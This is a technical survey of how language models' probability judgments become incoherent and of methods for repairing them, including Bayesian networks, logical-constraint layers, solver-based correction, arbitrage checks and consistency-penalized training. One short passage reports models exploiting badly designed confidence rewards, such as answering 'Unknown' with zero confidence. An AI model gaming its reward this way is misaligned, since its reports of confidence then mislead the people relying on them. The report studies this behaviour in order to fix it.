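Potash's newspaper example needs only two variables: whether the Gazette is careful and whether the factory closes. In a Bayesian network, arrows connect the variables, and the network stores each variable's probabilities given the variables that point to it. With rounder numbers than Potash's, a network with an arrow from the newspaper to the factory might store a probability of 0.25 that the Gazette is careful. It would also store probabilities of closure of 0.1 if the Gazette is careful and 0.4 if it is careless. (The arrow means only that one variable carries information about the other.) Multiplying the stored numbers gives the four atoms:

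| | Factory closes | Factory stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Gazette careful | 0.025 | 0.225 |
| Gazette careless | 0.300 | 0.450 |

To answer a question, a program adds up cells. The probability that the factory closes is 0.325, and the probability that it stays open is 0.675. If it closes, the probability that the Gazette was careful is 0.025/0.325, or about 0.08. The language models in Potash's test often gave a probability for closure that differed from the one their other answers implied. The network's answers can't conflict in this way because it has no separate number for closure. Its three stored numbers could be anything between 0 and 1, and its answers would still be coherent, though they could be wrong.

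A full probability table for 30 yes-or-no variables would have about a billion entries. A Bayesian network in which no variable has more than two arrows leading to it can specify all of those probabilities with at most 120 numbers, though calculating an answer from it can still take impractically long in the worst case.

The designers of early expert systems thought probability too demanding and used simpler rules. MYCIN, a program that Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford in the 1970s to diagnose bacterial infections, gave each rule a "certainty factor" between −1 and 1. When two rules supported the same conclusion with positive factors x and y, MYCIN combined them into x + y − xy, so two factors of 0.6 became 0.84. The formula treats the rules as independent evidence. If two newspapers copied one agency's report that a factory will close, the second newspaper adds no evidence,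 but the formula still raises the certainty from 0.6 to 0.84.

David Heckerman showed in 1986 that certainty factors make sense as probabilities only under strong independence assumptions, which real problems rarely meet. By then, Judea Pearl and others were developing Bayesian networks, which represent the newspaper example with a variable for the agency's report and an arrow from it to each paper. In 1988 Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter published a practical method for calculating exact probabilities in networks with few connections, and Bayesian networks largely replaced certainty factors over the following years.

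The guarantee covers only the variables that the designer included. The network above can't be used to calculate the probability that a buyer will rescue the factory. If the designer builds a second network for that question, the two networks can assign different probabilities to closure.

### Layers that rule out impossible answers

A neural network that labels pictures may give a separate probability for each label, such as 0.6 for "cat", 0.1 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal". If the labels are independent, these numbers define a distribution over the eight combinations of labels. But that distribution gives some probability to a cat that isn't an animal.

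Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, replace the network's last step with a layer that removes such combinations. Let q(y | x) be the probability that the network gives to a combination of labels y for a picture x, and let c(x, y) be 1 if the rules permit the combination and 0 if they forbid it. The layer's output is

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x),

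where Z(x) is the total probability of the permitted combinations. In the example, the rules forbid "cat", "dog" or both without "animal". The permitted combinations have a total probability of 0.68, and dividing by it gives 0.44 for "cat", 0.07 for "dog" and 0.74 for "animal".

The difficult part is Z, because the number of combinations doubles with each label. But a program doesn't have to list them. It can calculate

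Z = 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.4) × (0.1 + 0.9) + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.68.

The first term covers pictures of animals, where each of the other labels may or may not apply, and the second covers pictures with no animal. With 100 kinds of animal there would be about 10³⁰ combinations of labels, but an expression of the same form would need only a few hundred additions and multiplications.

A probabilistic circuit is a calculation of this form, built from sums and products. For the shortcut to work, the factors of each product must concern different labels, so that the program can total each factor separately and then multiply the totals. The terms of each sum must concern the same labels. Ahmed and colleagues use one circuit for the network's distribution and another for the rules. If both circuits divide up the labels in the same way, the time to find Z grows only with the product of their sizes.

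They tested the layer on finding the shortest path between two points on a 4 × 4 grid with some connections missing. A plain network produced a valid path in 7.0% of cases and the correct one in 5.6%. With the layer, every path was valid and 37.6% were correct. On 12 × 12 maps from the game *Warcraft II*, the layer raised the share of valid paths from 57% to 100% and the share that exactly matched the cheapest path from 55% to 78%. So even with the layer, more than a fifth of the paths on these maps were valid but differed from the recorded answer.

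The circuit for the Warcraft rules had a size of about 10¹⁰, and some sets of rules have no compact circuit. Someone also has to write the rules as logical formulas beforehand. If a rule wrongly excludes a combination, the layer assigns that combination zero probability, and no evidence in the picture can change that.

### Strings and propositions

A language model also defines a probability distribution, but over strings of tokens, the words and word fragments that it reads and writes. By the chain rule, the probability of a three-token string is

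P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁, x₂).

A language model's probabilities for the next token sum to 1 at every step, so its predictions about what text will follow are coherent. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) describes one technical exception, in which some probability can "leak" onto strings that never end. If the chance of stopping is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, the probabilities of all finite strings sum to only 0.5, and the other 0.5 goes to strings that never end. In practice, limiting the length of answers removes the problem.

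Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, prove from the chain rule that a true distribution gives a text the same probability whether one predicts its tokens forwards, backwards or in any other fixed order. To test this in trained models, they trained 27 versions of GPT-2 on neuroscience papers, with the tokens in forward, backward or shuffled order. Texts that were hard for the forward models to predict were also hard for the backward models, with correlations above 0.99. The forward models still predicted slightly better, by a margin that grew with model size, and the shuffled models did much worse. Each of these models has a coherent distribution over token sequences, but their differences show that they did not all learn the true one.

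Coherence over strings doesn't guarantee coherence over the propositions they express. "The factory will close" and "The plant is going to shut" may be true in exactly the same circumstances, but they are different strings, so they compete for probability as continuations of a text.

The same gap appears with questions. Suppose one conversation begins with "Will the factory close?" and another with "Will the factory stay open?" No string begins with both questions, so the laws of probability don't restrict how the chance of "yes" after one relates to the chance of "yes" after the other. A model can give "yes" a probability of 0.9 in both cases and still have a coherent distribution over strings, but its answers about the factory are incoherent because the two probabilities should sum to 1.

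Learning the training text perfectly would not fix this. Dragonevskiy imagines training texts by two authors, one who always asserts a claim and one who always denies it. They write equally often but tend to use different styles. A model that has learned these texts perfectly treats the style of a question as evidence about which author is writing. If each author uses their usual style 70% of the time, the model gives the claim a credence of 0.7 when asked in the first author's style and 0.3 when asked in the second's. A bettor can use the first style to sell the model a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true for 70 cents, then use the second style to buy the same ticket back for 30 cents, making 40 cents either way.

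Dragonevskiy accepts the objection that the model is reasoning correctly, since style is evidence about the author. But the user freely chooses how to word a question, and that choice is not evidence of whether the claim is true. The model is predicting what text comes next, while the user wants to know about the world. The example is highly simplified, and later training may teach a chatbot to ignore style, but ordinary text prediction gives it no incentive to.

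### Must a next-word predictor be incoherent?

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein makes the stronger claim that the architecture of language models guarantees incoherent answers. He grants the model what he calls semantic coherence, meaning that its probabilities for different strings reflect a single view of the propositions those strings express. He argues that the incoherence comes from how the model turns those probabilities into an answer.

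Suppose that A and B can't both happen, and that the model is undecided between three coherent views of how likely they are:

| | Weight | A | B | "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First view | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second view | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third view | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Most likely answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

A model that always gives its most likely answer gives 30% for A, because that answer has a probability of 0.4, more than any other. It gives 40% for B for the same reason. But two of the views, with a combined weight of 0.6, agree on 30% for "A or B", so the model gives 30% there too. Anyone who bets on these answers will buy $100 tickets on A and B for $30 and $40 and sell a $100 ticket on "A or B" for $30, losing $40 whatever happens. Choosing answers at random in proportion to their probabilities is worse, because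 the model may then give different answers to the same question.

The example is correct, but the incoherence comes from answering with the most likely number, which is a choice about how to use the network. It doesn't show that every next-word predictor must be incoherent. Without changing the network or its training, a short program could read the model's probability for each numerical answer and compute the weighted averages in the table, which are coherent. Given Goldstein's assumption of semantic coherence, this always works, because an average of coherent distributions is coherent.

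A model could also do the averaging before it answers, and then be nearly certain that "46%" is the right thing to say. Goldstein replies that training discourages this, because the text a model learns from contains varied claims about probability and training methods penalize extreme predictions. Those are reasons to expect some uncertainty, but they don't rule out the averaging, and he concedes that such a model is conceivable.

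Andrews and Sarkar found that arbitrage profits varied a hundredfold among current models, which also suggests that the architecture doesn't determine how incoherent they are. Current models also lack the semantic coherence that Goldstein grants them. In Li and colleagues' test, a model's answers often amounted to "no" for both a claim and its negation. This failure is more basic than the one in Goldstein's argument, and averaging would not fix it.

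Goldstein allows that a model can be coherent within one conversation. If it has already given 30% for A and 40% for B, and the two are mutually exclusive, it can use those answers to give 70% for "A or B". This fits Andrews and Sarkar's finding that asking all the questions in one request almost eliminated the incoherence. Goldstein suggests that each conversation may have its own agent, while the underlying model is not an agent.

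He also considers whether a model might hold coherent beliefs internally that its answers fail to express. He argues that these internal states would not count as beliefs, because beliefs combine with desires to produce actions, whereas a language model selects words by their probability. This distinction matters for the philosophy of mind, but an engineer who wants coherent probabilities can use the internal states whether or not they are beliefs.

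### Letting the model write the program

A language model can translate a question into a probabilistic program, a piece of code that describes how a situation could have come about by chance, and leave the calculation to an inference program. Suppose a user says that the Gazette printed a correction last week and asks how likely the factory is to close. The language model might write a program with these instructions:

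1. Make the Gazette careful with probability 0.25.
2. Make it print a correction with probability 0.6 if it is careful and 0.2 if it is careless.
3. Make the factory close with probability 0.1 if the Gazette is careful and 0.4 if it is careless.
4. Keep only the cases with a correction, and report how often the factory closes.

The inference program computes the probabilities of the four cases that include a correction. The case with a careful Gazette and a closure has a probability of 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.015. The other three are careful and open (0.135), careless and closed (0.06), and careless and open (0.09). All four sum to 0.3, and the two with a closure sum to 0.075, so the probability of closure is 0.075 / 0.3 = 0.25. The correction has lowered it from 0.325 because it makes the Gazette more likely to be careful. If the user then asks whether the factory will stay open, the same program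 gives 0.75.

This arrangement guarantees coherence only while the system keeps the same program. If the language model writes a new one in the next conversation and starts with a 0.4 chance that the Gazette is careful, the probability of closure becomes 0.20 and the probability of staying open becomes 0.80. The first conversation's 0.25 for closure and the second's 0.80 for staying open then sum to 1.05 instead of 1. One response is to generate many programs and combine them. Justin Domke's *Large Language Bayes* (2025) does this, giving more weight to programs that predict the observed data well. The combined answers are coherent if the system keeps the whole weighted collection and uses it for every question.

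Exact calculation is not always possible. According to *Stochastic Summaries* (2026), a program may have too many possible paths, its probabilities may have no formula, or the problem may be undecidable, meaning no method can solve every case. The usual alternative is to run the program many times and count. If 300 of 1,000 runs include a correction and the factory closes in 81 of those 300, the estimate is 0.27. This is off by 0.02, but the system's answers are coherent if it counts them all from the same 300 runs. The factory stays open in the other 219, which gives 0.73, so the two estimates sum to 1. If the system uses fresh runs for each question, the second batch might give 0.76 for staying open, and the estimates would sum to 1.03.

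*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) describes a system that prompts a language model for programs that fit some examples. The language model can give different probabilities to two programs that do exactly the same thing, because their text differs. The system groups programs by what they do and adds up the weights in each group. For instance, if two versions of a function have weights of 0.2 and 0.15, the function has a weight of 0.35. The same approach would work for sentences if a system could reliably tell which ones mean the same thing.

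Translation from ordinary language is the weakest part of the arrangement. If a user asks whether the factory will "shut", the language model has to decide whether a two-week holiday closure counts, and it may choose the wrong meaning. It may also leave out something important, such as a buyer who wants to save the factory. The inference program can't detect either mistake, and its answers will look just as consistent as good ones.

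### Repairing answers afterwards

A fixed module can instead correct the language model's answers. The simplest kind uses projection, which replaces an incoherent set of credences with the nearest coherent set. Hess and Levine prove that, for a broad class of distance measures, there is exactly one nearest coherent set, so the module never has to choose between equally close ones.

But the choice of measure can matter a great deal. Suppose a model gives an event a credence of 0.01 under one wording and 0.5 under another. With the measure that corresponds to the logarithmic score, the module averages the log-odds of the two credences and gets about 0.09. If it swaps the roles of the old and new credences in that measure, it takes the ordinary average, 0.255. Hess and Levine show that the ordinary average is the best estimate if each credence is a frequency from a separate experiment of the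 same size. Two wordings put to one model are hardly separate experiments, so that result doesn't settle which measure to use.

Projection improves the total score in every outcome, but only if the module has the right logical relations. If it wrongly treats "the factory will shut for the holidays" as a rewording of "the factory will close", sensible credences of 0.9 and 0.1 both become 0.5.

*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) stores a language model's yes-or-no answers about animals and plants, together with the model's confidence in each. It also has 2,612 weighted rules, such as that dogs have tails and that birds are not fish, based on relations from existing databases of common knowledge. A program called a MaxSAT solver looks for the set of answers with the lowest total penalty for breaking rules and overriding the model's answers.

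Suppose the model assigns confidence 0.9 to the claim that a swallow is a bird and 0.6 to the claim that it is a fish. Keeping both answers would break a rule and incur a penalty of 1, so the solver changes the second answer, for a penalty of 0.6. The system can then add the corrected answer to the prompt for a related question. The model first answered that swallows have gills, but it answered correctly once the prompt stated that a swallow is not a fish. Kassner and colleagues found that the solver and these added statements made the system's answers more consistent and more accurate.

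In *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022) removed the need for a prepared list of rules. In their system, ConCoRD, a second language model classifies whether one answer implies or contradicts another, and a MaxSAT solver again selects among the answers. For example, a model may name Tbilisi as the capital of both Afghanistan and Georgia. ConCoRD detects the conflict and changes the answer for Afghanistan to the model's second choice, Kabul.

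On the BeliefBank questions, ConCoRD raised the consistency of a model's answers, measured as the share of applicable rules they obeyed, from 83.5% to 92.0%. It also raised their F1 score, a measure of accuracy that suits questions whose answer is usually "no", from 0.831 to 0.914. With the prepared rules instead of the estimated ones, consistency was slightly higher, at 93.4%, but the F1 score was lower, at 0.862.

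Neither system guarantees consistency, because the solver may break a rule when obeying it would carry a larger penalty than breaking it. If a model is 95% confident that a particular dog has no tail, the solver may reasonably let that answer stand as an exception to the rule that dogs have tails. Both systems also return yes-or-no answers, which lose information about uncertain events, where a credence of 0.3 is more useful than "no". ConCoRD also compares answers only in pairs, so it can miss a conflict among three, such as "no" for A, "no" for B and "yes" for "A or B".

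### Arbitrage against the model's own answers

Given a question, the ArbitrageForecaster of Paleka and colleagues generates logically related ones, such as the negation or a rewording, and asks a language model to give a probability for each, including the original. It then finds the consistent probabilities that would earn a bettor the largest guaranteed profit against the model's answers, and returns the one for the original question.

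A forecaster that corrects a model's answer to a question by combining it with the answer to a rewording may still be inconsistent. Suppose the model gives a question a credence of 0.5, a rewording of it 0.6, and a rewording of the rewording 0.7. Asked the original question, the forecaster combines 0.5 and 0.6 into about 0.55. Asked the first rewording, it combines 0.6 and 0.7 into about 0.65. The two answers still differ because each correction makes only one pair of answers agree, and the forecaster uses a different pair each time.

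Applying the method to its own output brings the answers closer together. Paleka and colleagues prove that if the credences settle at values strictly between 0 and 1, the inconsistency on that check shrinks towards zero. But the cost multiplies with each round. Using all ten of their checks takes 49 calls to a language model per question, and four rounds would take almost 6 million calls, or about $2,500 per question even with a cheap model. They therefore tested only a few checks, with GPT-4o mini on questions from news articles. In the table, lower numbers are better throughout:

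| | No correction | Four rounds on negation | Four rounds on rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency on negation | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 |
| Inconsistency on rewording | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| Average over all ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 |

Correcting for negation nearly removed that inconsistency but made the forecaster less consistent overall and less accurate. Inconsistency rose most on a check of conditional probability, from 0.062 to 0.131. Correcting for rewording slightly improved both overall consistency and accuracy. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't reliably improve accuracy.

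This is consistent with the theorem that a suitable correction always improves the score, because the theorem concerns the total score over all the questions in the correction, and the forecaster reports only one of them. Suppose a model gives an event a credence of 0.8 and its negation 0.4. The correction changes these to about 0.71 and 0.29. If the event happens, the squared error on the negation falls from 0.16 to 0.08, but the error on the original question rises from 0.04 to 0.08. If GPT-4o mini was worse at judging negated questions, mixing in its answers to them would have made its forecasts worse. Answers to two ordinary wordings of a question are more likely to be about equally good, and averaging them would reduce random error.

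### Probabilities from inside the model

A model's internal activity may contain better probabilities than its answers do. To read credences from it, the method of Burns and colleagues that Hess and Levine discuss trains a function to minimize

(q + r − 1)² + min(q, r)²,

where q is the credence in a claim and r the credence in its negation. The first term penalizes incoherence. The second stops the function from answering 0.5 to everything, but it also favours certainty. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 incur a penalty of 0.09, while 1 and 0 incur none. That may suit a test of what a model takes to be true, but it is a poor way to obtain probabilities for uncertain events. Hess and Levine propose extending the first term to many related events and wordings.

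Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, built the rule for negation into the function that computes an event's probability. Their program compresses a question's embedding, the list of numbers that represents its text inside a model, into a few numbers and learns to reconstruct the embedding from them. It also learns to produce the embedding of the opposite question when the sign of the first number, z, is reversed. They treat z as the log-odds of the event, so the event's probability is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Reversing the sign of z gives the probability of the opposite event, and the two probabilities always sum to 1.

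They trained the program on 1,728 questions about dice, without giving it the correct probabilities or the model's stated ones, and tested it on 480 others. The results for Google's Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, were:

| Source of the credences | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| The model's stated answers | 0.137 | 0.093 |
| Stated answers, each divided by the pair's sum | 0.002 | 0.101 |
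| Embeddings | 0.038 | 0.101 |

The embeddings gave much more coherent credences than the model's stated answers, but not perfectly coherent. The two credences sum to exactly 1 only if the program processes one question and reverses the sign of z to answer the other. In the test, it processed the questions separately, and the second z was only approximately the negative of the first. Dividing each stated answer by the sum of the pair gave more coherent credences than the embedding method, with about the same accuracy and no training. However, it requires asking both questions, while the embedding method needs only one. Asking the model about both events in a single prompt and letting it reason before answering improved both coherence and accuracy.

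The embedding method also covers only an event and its opposite. Reversing a sign works for negation because doing either twice gives back the original. The rule for "A or B" has no such symmetry, so enforcing it would require a different structure.

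## How can a system be trained to be coherent?

Training can encourage a system to follow any rule of probability that a program can check, without needing a separate structure for each rule. Developers have to do this deliberately, because the standard training objective for language models can favour incoherent answers.

### What ordinary training rewards

The standard training objective is to minimize the negative log-likelihood, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the text that came next. Dragonevskiy's two authors illustrate a theorem about this objective. One asserts a claim and the other denies it, and each usually writes in a different style. Let ρ be the correlation between style and author, so that each author uses their usual style with probability (1 + ρ)/2. The ideal predictor gives the claim a credence of (1 + ρ)/2 in the first author's style and (1 − ρ)/2 in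 the second's. With a correlation of 0.6, these are 0.8 and 0.2. A bettor can then buy a $1 ticket on the claim for 20 cents in the second style and sell one for 80 cents in the first, for a sure gain of 60 cents per ticket, or 30 cents per dollar of total stake.

A model that ignored style and always answered 0.5 would be coherent, but its average loss would be 0.693, compared with 0.500 for the ideal predictor. Training on these texts would therefore make a coherent model incoherent. More data or a larger model would only bring its answers closer to 0.8 and 0.2.

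A user's choice of wording isn't evidence about the claim, even though style is evidence about an author. Dragonevskiy therefore wants credences to be equal across any wordings the developer has declared equivalent. Negative log-likelihood doesn't compare the answers to those wordings, so he concludes that only an added term that compares them can make them agree. This is slightly too strong. If the developer rewrote every text in both styles, ρ would be zero and the ideal predictor would answer 0.5 in each, though someone would still have to say which wordings are equivalent.

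A larger experiment with consistent but disagreeing simulated authors also produced incoherent models. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, invented a language whose sentences state only which of two objects comes first in an ordering of 200 objects. They built 60 training sets, each containing 100,000 texts by 15 simulated authors, who each had a consistent ordering but partly disagreed with one another. They trained a small language model from scratch on each set. The models' credences in a sentence and its negation summed to about 1, but they changed with the order of the preceding sentences and often broke the rule that P(A) · P(B given A) equals P(B) · P(A given B).

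Some models also broke a transitivity rule in more than 15% of cases. The rule requires the credence in "a comes before c" to be at least the product of the credences in "a comes before b" and "b comes before c". As Betz and Richardson acknowledge, it isn't a law of probability. If a third of the authors believe the order is abc, a third bca and a third cab, then two thirds believe a comes before b, two thirds believe b comes before c, and only one third believe a comes before c. A model with those credences breaks the rule, since 2/3 × 2/3 is more than 1/3, but it is coherent because a single probability distribution over the three orders yields all its credences. The other two failures are better evidence of incoherence.

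### Loss as a kind of inconsistency

Oliver Richardson (2022), in *Loss as the Inconsistency of a Probabilistic Dependency Graph*, gives a theory that helps explain what ordinary training leaves out. His graphs can hold several probability distributions over the same variables even if they conflict, each with a weight for how reliable it is. For simple, unconditional distributions, the inconsistency of the graph is

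the minimum over μ of β₁D(μ ‖ p₁) + … + βₙD(μ ‖ pₙ),

where the pᵢ are the stated distributions, the βᵢ are their weights, and μ is any single distribution over all the variables. D is relative entropy, which measures how badly pᵢ fits if μ is correct.

Suppose the graph contains a model's distribution p and the certain information that outcome x occurred. Then μ must give x probability 1, and the inconsistency is −ln p(x), the usual training loss. Squared error also measures an inconsistency of this kind if the prediction and the correct answer both have normally distributed noise. Ordinary training therefore already reduces inconsistency, but only between the model's predictions and the data.

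In the election example, a system gave credences of 0.5 to A, 0.3 to B and 0.7 to "A or B", where A and B can't both win. If A wins, the inconsistency between that result and the credence of 0.5 in A is 0.693. The same definition measures the conflict among the three credences. With equal weights, the single distribution that fits them best gives 0.462, 0.269 and 0.731, and the inconsistency is 0.0076. This is the correction that goes with the logarithmic score. An objective that scores each answer separately doesn't measure the conflict among the answers. A developer can put both kinds of inconsistency into one graph, but still has to choose the weights. With equal weights, the conflict among the answers would count for about a ninetieth as much as the conflict with one election result.

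### Adding a consistency term

Pres and colleagues describe a general way to score answers together. A function φ is 0 if a group of answers is consistent and −1 if it isn't, and E[φ] is its average over the model's possible answers. Let L(θ) be the original objective for a model with parameters θ, with higher values better. The consistency requirement can then enter training in three forms:

| Form | Objective | Effect |
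|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | Maximize L(θ) subject to E[φ] = 0 | Allows only parameters that give consistent answers |
| Soft constraint | Maximize L(θ) + λE[φ] | Trades consistency against the original goal |
| Posterior regularization | Maximize L(θ) − min D(q ‖ p_θ), over consistent distributions q | Pulls the model's distribution p_θ towards the nearest consistent one |

The hard form would guarantee consistency on the training questions, but nobody knows how to find the parameters of a large network that satisfy it exactly. Posterior regularization resembles projection, but it uses the nearest consistent distribution as a training target instead of replacing the model's answers with it afterwards. Pres and colleagues keep L(θ) in all three forms because a model can satisfy φ trivially, for example by giving every question the same empty answer.

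A graded penalty is more useful for training credences than a score of 0 or −1, because it shows which way to change each credence. Let a, b and c be the credences in A, B and "A or B". The penalty (a + b − c)² is 0.01 for the system's answers. Its gradient, the rate at which it grows as each credence rises, is 0.2 for a, 0.2 for b and −0.2 for c. Training moves against the gradient, so it lowers a and b and raises c. If the three credences could move independently, a step of one sixth of the gradient would give 0.467, 0.267 and 0.733, the same values as projection by squared distance.

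If a network computes each credence from its log-odds, a small step changes a about 40% more than b or c, because a given change in log-odds has the largest effect when the credence is near 0.5. A credence of 0.99 would hardly move. The step also changes the model's answers to other questions, because the answers share parameters.

A penalty can also carry information from one question to another. If A wins and training raises a to 1 while b and c stay at 0.3 and 0.7, the gap grows to 0.6. The penalty then lowers b to 0 and raises c to 1, which are both correct, although nobody supplied those answers. A wrong answer about A would spread in the same way.

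Andrews proposes using the arbitrage profit as the penalty, which in this example is |a + b − c|/3. It is zero only when the whole list of credences is coherent, so a developer doesn't have to choose which rules to enforce. Its gradient is also as large for a small gap as for a large one, whereas the squared penalty's gradient shrinks as the gap closes. Andrews suggests having a second model search for questions that expose the first model's incoherence, and asking each question in several wordings so that the penalty also covers differences in credence between wordings.

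### Learning from texts and from a Bayesian model

A developer can also encourage coherence by choosing what the model learns from. After the first stage of their experiment, Betz and Richardson trained each model on texts it had written. They did four runs of 300 steps for each of the 60 models. At each step, the model continued 200 prompts built from sentences it strongly believed. A program took well-formed sentences from the texts to which the model gave the highest probability, hid the word that gives the order, and trained the model to fill it in. It also mixed in four original sentences for every ten new ones. A model that believes "a comes before b" and "b comes before c" may write "a comes before c", and training on that sentence strengthens the model's belief in it.

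This self-training substantially reduced violations of the multiplication rule and made credences depend less on the order of the preceding sentences. It didn't make the models reliably certain of a sentence they had just read, perhaps because the training texts almost never repeated one. The method also reinforces strong beliefs whether or not they are true. Many disputes in this artificial world have no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the models became more accurate.

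Betz and Richardson next trained the models on a sentence that contradicted something all the authors had agreed on. Models that kept writing and learning from their own texts came to believe it, and adjusted their other credences roughly as conditionalization requires. In another test, the models wrote no new texts. The researchers instead trained them on the new sentence along with varying sets of the beliefs they had held just before it. Transitivity violations then more than quadrupled, and the credences became uninformative. Changing one belief without working out its consequences can evidently make a model's credences much less coherent.

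A language model can also be trained to imitate a program that calculates the right answers. Andrews reports that Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on the predictions of a Bayesian model, and that the language models became much better at applying Bayes' rule, including on new tasks. In the example of the factory and the Gazette, the program could be the small Bayesian network that calculates the chance of closure as 0.325, and as 0.25 after the newspaper prints a correction. The language model would learn to give those numbers when it reads the story. Its answers would be coherent only to the extent that it imitated the program successfully, and the method needs training problems simple enough to calculate.

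Some recent models may need little such training. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, modern reasoning models with reasoning turned on came close to the exact answer on one of the two tasks, 20Q, regardless of how many observations they had to combine.

### Rewarding good forecasts

True probabilities are coherent, so training a model to forecast accurately should also make it more coherent. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. They trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. The model answered each question several times, and training made the answers with above-average rewards more likely. Each answer consisted of a name or phrase and a probability q,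 and its reward was

- 1 + [1 − (1 − q)²] if the answer was correct,
- −q² if it was wrong.

The first 1 rewards accuracy, and the rest is a version of the Brier score.

Chandak and colleagues then applied the consistency checks of Paleka and colleagues to the model's forecasts of events up to 2028. The forecasts' consistency had improved by 44% on the measure based on a bettor's profit and by 19% on the measure that allows for noise. The reward did not compare one answer with another, so this improvement was a by-product of learning to forecast.

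When Chandak and colleagues used the Brier part alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. If its best guess has a 10% chance of being right and it honestly states 0.1, it scores 0.19 when right and -0.01 when wrong, an average of only 0.01. Answering "Unknown" with zero confidence always scores 0. The accuracy term adds 1 for a right answer, which raises the average reward for guessing to 0.11, and with it the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The added 1 doesn't depend on the stated probability, so the model still gets the highest average reward by stating its true confidence.

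The ordinary Brier score would have been a worse choice here, because a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models exploit badly designed confidence rewards on practical datasets, and that accuracy falls mostly on harder questions.

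Matta and colleagues instead penalized incoherence directly with Reinforcement Learning from Exploitation, which trains a model against Dutch books on four kinds of related questions. This method made models more coherent than fine-tuning on the Brier score did. The advantage held on data unlike the training data as well as on similar data, where it is unsurprising because the method trains on incoherence itself. This result is compatible with that of Chandak and colleagues, because training on outcomes may improve coherence, but less than a direct penalty does.

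### Training against a bettor

Dragonevskiy's experiments show most clearly what a direct penalty can do and how it can fail. He trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer questions about known facts, and added a penalty equal to the largest profit a bettor could make by combining two bets. The bets were either on a claim and its negation, or on the same claim in the Russian and English formats of his earlier test. If the model assigns credence p to a claim and r to its negation, the profit is |p + r − 1|/2.

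In the first four runs, the median profit from negation fell to 0.003 on claims the model hadn't trained on, compared with 0.331 for models trained on the facts alone. But average accuracy fell from 95% to 70% on questions that required chaining two comparisons together. One run got 97.5% of these questions right, while two did no better than chance. In those two, the model's answers agreed with each other but no longer reliably matched the truth.

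The penalty can't prevent such collapses because, for a true claim and its negation, it is zero whether the network's credences are 1 and 0, 0.5 and 0.5, or 0 and 1. The accuracy theorem guarantees an improvement only from moving to the nearest coherent credences, and a network can end up with other coherent credences.

Dragonevskiy therefore added a scoring term, 0.5 × (p − t)², for claims in the bets whose truth was known, where t is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. He scored their negations against 1 − t. He left out claims about invented people and objects, since 0.5 is a sensible answer to them. When p and r are both 0.5, scoring a true claim and its negation raises p and lowers r by equal amounts, so the sum stays at 1 and the consistency penalty doesn't counteract the change. The first runs had also trained on known facts, but without scoring the claims and negations in the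 bets directly against the truth.

He ran the new version ten times. To see how much of the effect came from the bettor, he later trained models with the scoring term but no bettor:

| Training | Median profit from negation | Mean profit across formats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Facts | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and scoring term | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, scoring term and bettor | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

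The fall from 0.282 to 0.0015 means that the typical error in the sum of the two credences shrank from 0.56 to 0.003. The scoring term alone more than halved the profit from negation, but only the bettor improved agreement between the two formats. Accuracy on new facts was 85% with the full method and 83% with training on facts alone, a difference within the variation between runs.

Eight of the ten runs met Dragonevskiy's standard for avoiding collapse. The scoring term may not be the only reason, because he had also reduced the weight on the bettor's profit from 1 to 0.3 and begun saving the best version from each run, judged partly by accuracy. Four further runs with the weight back at 1 stayed accurate, so the lower weight wasn't essential. But those runs also saved the best version, so their results can't separate the effect of doing that from the effect of the scoring term.

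### How far the training carries over

The bettor could combine only two bets, and Dragonevskiy's theorem about bettors of limited size had led him to expect no improvement on rules that link three claims. The model did improve on transitivity. The average profit was 0.0036 before training, 0.020 after training on facts alone and 0.0015 after the full method. Training on facts alone therefore made the model less coherent about comparisons, and the bettor prevented this even though it never made the three-way bets. The first experiment had found no clear improvement on conjunctions.

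The training also carried over to a new wording, though imperfectly. Dragonevskiy repeated the experiment with Phi-3.5, a model from another family, and tested it on a Russian phrase for negation absent from training. The median profit was 0.0052, compared with 0.126 without the bettor and practically zero with the familiar phrase. The average profit from negation was still 0.076, so the model handled most pairs almost perfectly but a minority badly.

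In these experiments, a program already had the relations between claims, but in ordinary text they have to be found. Dragonevskiy tested a small network that divided its stake among four genuine Dutch books and four false ones, which paired a claim with the negation of an unrelated claim. Its inputs were the prices and surface features such as shared words, without labels showing which books were genuine. It learned to put 75% of its stake on the genuine ones, up from about 50%. The model trained against it became about as coherent as the one trained against the exact bettor, but its accuracy on chained comparisons was 74%, down from 91%.

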